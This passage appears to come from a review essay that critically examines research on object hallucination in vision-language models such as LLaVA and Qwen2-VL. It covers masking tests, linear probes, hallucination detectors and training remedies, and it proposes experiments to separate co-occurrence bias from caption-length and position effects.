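Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination*, tested how models handle pictures from their own training data. They took 500 pictures from COCO's training set, covered one object in each with a black rectangle, and asked the models whether the object was in the original picture and whether it was in the masked one.

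LLaVA-1.5-7B wrongly answered "yes" for 51.0% of the masked pictures. The rate for Qwen2-VL rose with model size, from 5.8% for the smallest version to 22.2% for the middle one and 35.8% for the largest. LLaVA-1.5 did better on similar pictures from COCO's validation set, which it had not seen in training. The researchers interpret this as a training bias, in which the model relies on learned patterns instead of what the picture shows.

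"Yes" is sometimes a reasonable answer to these questions. If a lead runs from someone's hand to a black rectangle, a person might well say there is a dog in the picture. The rectangle also partly reveals the object's outline, as the withheld patches do in SpurLens. These error rates are therefore likely to be higher than they would be for pictures that never contained the object.

The masking also doesn't test co-occurrence directly, because the researchers didn't use it to compare objects that often appear together with objects that rarely do. They give only one example of that comparison, an image containing a remote control, a bed and a person. When the model captioned it, the absent objects "TV" and "laptop" received higher output scores than absent objects that seldom appear with a remote control. A learned association would produce this result, but one example can't show how often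 it happens.

### Whether the model registers that an object is missing

Li and colleagues then looked for the source of the error inside LLaVA-1.5-7B by training linear probes to detect an object from the features at several points in the network. On masked pictures, the probes were right more than 95% of the time at most of these points, with a low of 94.92%, while the model's own answers were right 80.79% of the time. They concluded that the features correctly encode the object's absence and that the error arises mainly in the output layer, which turns the last features into word scores.

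The evidence is much narrower than this conclusion. The probes covered only one object, dogs, and the test had 177 pictures. The two scores correspond to 168 and 143 correct answers, a difference of 25. Dogs also seem to be an easy case, since the same model was right on only 49.0% of masked pictures in the main test.

A more serious problem is that the test set contained only pictures with the dog masked, so a probe that always answered "no dog" would have scored 100%. The probes had trained on equal numbers of pictures with and without dogs, so they probably learned to tell the two apart, but their score on masked pictures can't confirm it.

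It is also too early to blame the output layer. The probes used an average of the features at many positions, but the output layer uses only those at the final position. If information about the missing dog is present at other positions but doesn't reach the final one, the fault is in an earlier layer.

A broader study of internal signals gives only partial support. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven ways of spotting false objects in captions, five of which use a model's internal features or attention. Attention is the weighting that determines how much a word draws on each part of the image and the preceding text. The study measured how often each method rated a false mention as more suspicious than a correct one, where chance is 50%. Averaged over six models, the best method scored 81.3%.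 Using only a word's position in the caption, with later words counted as more suspicious, scored 79.7%.

Some of the methods relied on an object's position in the caption. When Chen and colleagues gave LLaVA-1.5-13B a blank grey picture but kept the original caption, two attention-based methods did almost as well as before, so they can't have been checking the objects against the image. Asking the model to describe the smallest or least obvious things first moved false objects earlier in the caption, and the same two methods fell to near chance.

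These results don't refute the dog experiment, because the study left out trained probes and the word position doesn't vary in a fixed yes-or-no question. One result gives the experiment some support. A method that checks how well the features of the image patches predict the object averaged 76.2% and failed on blank pictures, as a method that uses the image should. The features therefore carry some information about what is missing.

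Chen and colleagues separated false words that the model still predicted for a blank picture from those that changed. On the words that changed, methods based on internal signals had no consistent advantage over methods that used only the output probabilities. This also counts against the idea that the internal features are generally more accurate than the output.

### Training the output layer to unlearn false reports

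Li and colleagues used their diagnosis to design a remedy called Obliviate. They had each model caption pictures from its training data, extracted the parts of sentences that mentioned absent objects, and trained the output layer to make those parts less likely:

loss = loss on correct text + α × log-probability of the false parts

Lowering the second term makes the false parts less probable. The first term keeps the model writing normally, and α sets the balance between the two. The method changes only about 2% of the model's weights. The table shows its effect on the masking test, in percent. The recognition rates after training are derived from the paper's other numbers.

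| Model | False "yes", before | False "yes", after | Present objects recognised, before | Present objects recognised, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 51.0 | 15.8 | 95.4 | 82.0 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 33.8 | 20.0 | 92.8 | 85.8 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 5.8 | 8.4 | 88.4 | 92.2 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 22.2 | 9.6 | 96.2 | 92.2 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 35.8 | 9.6 | 94.6 | 85.0 |

False reports fell sharply for four of the models, but those models also missed more objects. Total accuracy rose, though a stricter threshold for "yes" can by itself improve accuracy in a model that answers "yes" too often. A fairer baseline would be the original model with such a threshold.

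In free descriptions, the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's responses with a false object fell from 46.7% to 34.7%. For the largest Qwen2-VL, it fell only from 15.4% to 15.2%. The method also penalises all false objects, whether or not they usually accompany what is in the picture, so its success doesn't show that co-occurrence caused the false reports.

### Caption length, word position and repetition

Mentions of objects become less accurate towards the end of a long caption. Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention*, found that early errors contribute to later ones. When they removed false objects from the second sentence of a description and let the model continue, the following sentences contained fewer false objects and more real ones.

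Co-occurrence may still be involved through the text the model has already written. For example, a false "desk" in the second sentence could lead to a false "mouse" in the third. A simpler explanation is that models name the large, obvious objects first and make more mistakes on the small ones they name later.

Position can also distort studies of the cause. Some researchers have reported that models pay less attention to the image when they name a false object, which would suggest that they are relying on language instead. Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2026), in *HaloProbe*, found that this pattern mostly reverses when one compares words at the same position. Attention to the image falls as a caption gets longer, and false objects tend to come late. These invented figures show how the average can mislead:

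| | Early in the caption | Late in the caption | Average attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct objects | 80 mentions, attention 10 | 20 mentions, attention 4 | 8.8 |
| False objects | 20 mentions, attention 11 | 80 mentions, attention 5 | 6.2 |

False objects get more attention than correct ones at both positions, but less when averaged across them. Repetition also affects the comparison, because models repeat correct objects more often than false ones, and later mentions get less attention than the first. Among first mentions at the same position, the difference in attention between correct and false objects largely disappeared.

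Their detector, HaloProbe, handles this by estimating two probabilities separately. One, g, is the probability that an object is correct given only its position and repetition. The other, f, comes from internal signals, after balancing the training data so that position and repetition no longer predict the answer. The detector combines them as

probability of being correct = f × g / [f × g + (1 − f) × (1 − g)]

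The rule from the desk example applies here too. With g = 60% and f = 25% (odds of 3 to 1 against), the result is again 33%. Zohrabi and colleagues use the score to choose among candidate captions, without changing the model. They report fewer false objects than with methods that alter a model's attention.

### Words written with little use of the image

A model may also write a plausible sentence without consulting the picture much. Shen, Wu and Rajan (2026), in *Reducing Object Hallucination in LVLMs via Emphasizing Image-Negative Tokens*, measured this by adding heavy noise to an image and recalculating the probability of each word in the original caption:

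visual dependence = (p_clean − p_noisy) / max(p_clean, p_noisy)

A word whose probability falls from 80% to 20% has a visual dependence of 0.75. The researchers classed words with values between −0.25 and 0.25 as unaffected by the image. In LLaVA's descriptions of 500 COCO pictures, most of the falsely reported objects were in this range, often as part of common combinations.

Most correct objects also had low values, so a low value doesn't mean that a word is wrong. The test also leaves the earlier words in the caption unchanged. If they already mention a desk and a keyboard, adding noise to the picture will have little effect on "mouse", even if the model originally detected one. About 95% of false objects were within three tokens of an unaffected token, but that would be likely for almost any word, since most tokens were unaffected.

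The study's remedy gives more weight in training to words that become more likely when the image is noisy. On one training set, it lowered the share of LLaVA's captions with a false object from 57.0% to 48.8%, while recall of real objects fell from 78.7% to 77.6%. Giving more weight instead to words that depend on the image also lowered the share on this training set, to 52.2%. Shen and colleagues say this second weighting should increase false objects, and it did in some of their tests.

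Shorter captions had a much larger effect. Training the model to stop earlier cut the average caption length from 105 to 57 and the share of captions with a false object to 24.4%, but recall fell to 66.9%.

A model's expectations from language can be hard to distinguish from its expectations based on the rest of the picture. *HalLoc* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2025) tested both with yes-or-no questions about attributes, relationships and scenes, using wrong options that commonly go with either the text or the picture. On scenes, accuracy was 35% for the language version and 33% for the picture version, well below the 50% expected from guessing. The published rates imply that models said "yes" to about 96% of the false scenes but only about 65% of the true ones. A general habit of saying "yes" can't explain that difference, so the false options themselves must have made "yes" more likely. However,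 the two versions' results are too similar to show which kind of expectation mattered more, and they concern scenes rather than objects.

### Comparing other remedies

Peng and colleagues built their remedy, SENTINEL, on the finding that early errors lead to later ones. A model writes several versions of its next sentence, and two object detectors check which objects are in the picture. The model then learns to prefer a correct sentence over a false one at the point where the first error would appear. They report about 92% fewer responses with false objects for LLaVA-1.5-7B, with no loss on general question-answering tests.

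Rankings of remedies from different studies are unreliable. Peng and colleagues found that POVID, an older method that also trains on preferred and rejected answers, reduced the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's responses with false objects from 52.7% to 33.4%. Li and colleagues tested POVID on the same model, using a benchmark with the same name as Peng's, and found that the share rose slightly, from 46.7% to 48.1%.

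Other researchers intervene inside the network. In *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA*, Sandhu, Senapati and Kammachi (2026) selected 32 attention heads (units that each compute their own attention) that used the image less around false objects. Intervening on these heads lowered the share of captions with a false object from 37.0% to 23.0%, but recall also fell, from 78% to 70%. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pair of internal pathways in five models with different designs. Suppressing one pathway reduced false reports on POPE's adversarial questions by up to 76% and lowered accuracy by at most 2 points.

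The paper suggests that this structure develops during training, since models with different designs share it. This is consistent with models learning co-occurrence, but training could also give them a general tendency to answer "yes".

### Experiments that would separate the causes

Researchers could separate the effect of co-occurrence from the effects of caption length and position by comparing how often models mention absent objects that usually appear with the pictured ones and absent objects that rarely do. They would compare the two kinds at the same point in captions of the same length, counting only first mentions. If position alone caused the errors, both kinds should appear equally often. Yes-or-no questions avoid the problem because the model doesn't write a caption first.

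Testing whether a model ignores the image requires asking the same question about different pictures. SpurLens did this by asking about birds in pictures with and without a feeder. The answers differed, which would not happen if a model ignored the picture completely. But the language model might still add the bird after the encoder correctly detects the feeder. Giving the language model a written list of the objects instead of the picture would show how often it adds a bird by itself.

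None of this would prove that the captions taught the association. To show that, researchers would have to train several models on datasets that differ only in how often chosen pairs of objects appear together. One dataset might include most of the pictures of desks with mice, while another might replace many of them with pictures of desks alone and mice alone, so that each object is equally common in both. If captions are the cause, false reports of mice on desks should rise as the two appear together more often, while false reports for unchanged pairs should stay the same. Changing the pairs only in the encoder's training data, and then only in the later training data, would show at which stage the model learns the association.

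Such an experiment looks feasible. Stojnić and colleagues trained encoders on selected subsets of LAION to study camera traces, and Qu and Xie trained their own LLaVA on top of a CLIP encoder whose training captions they could count.
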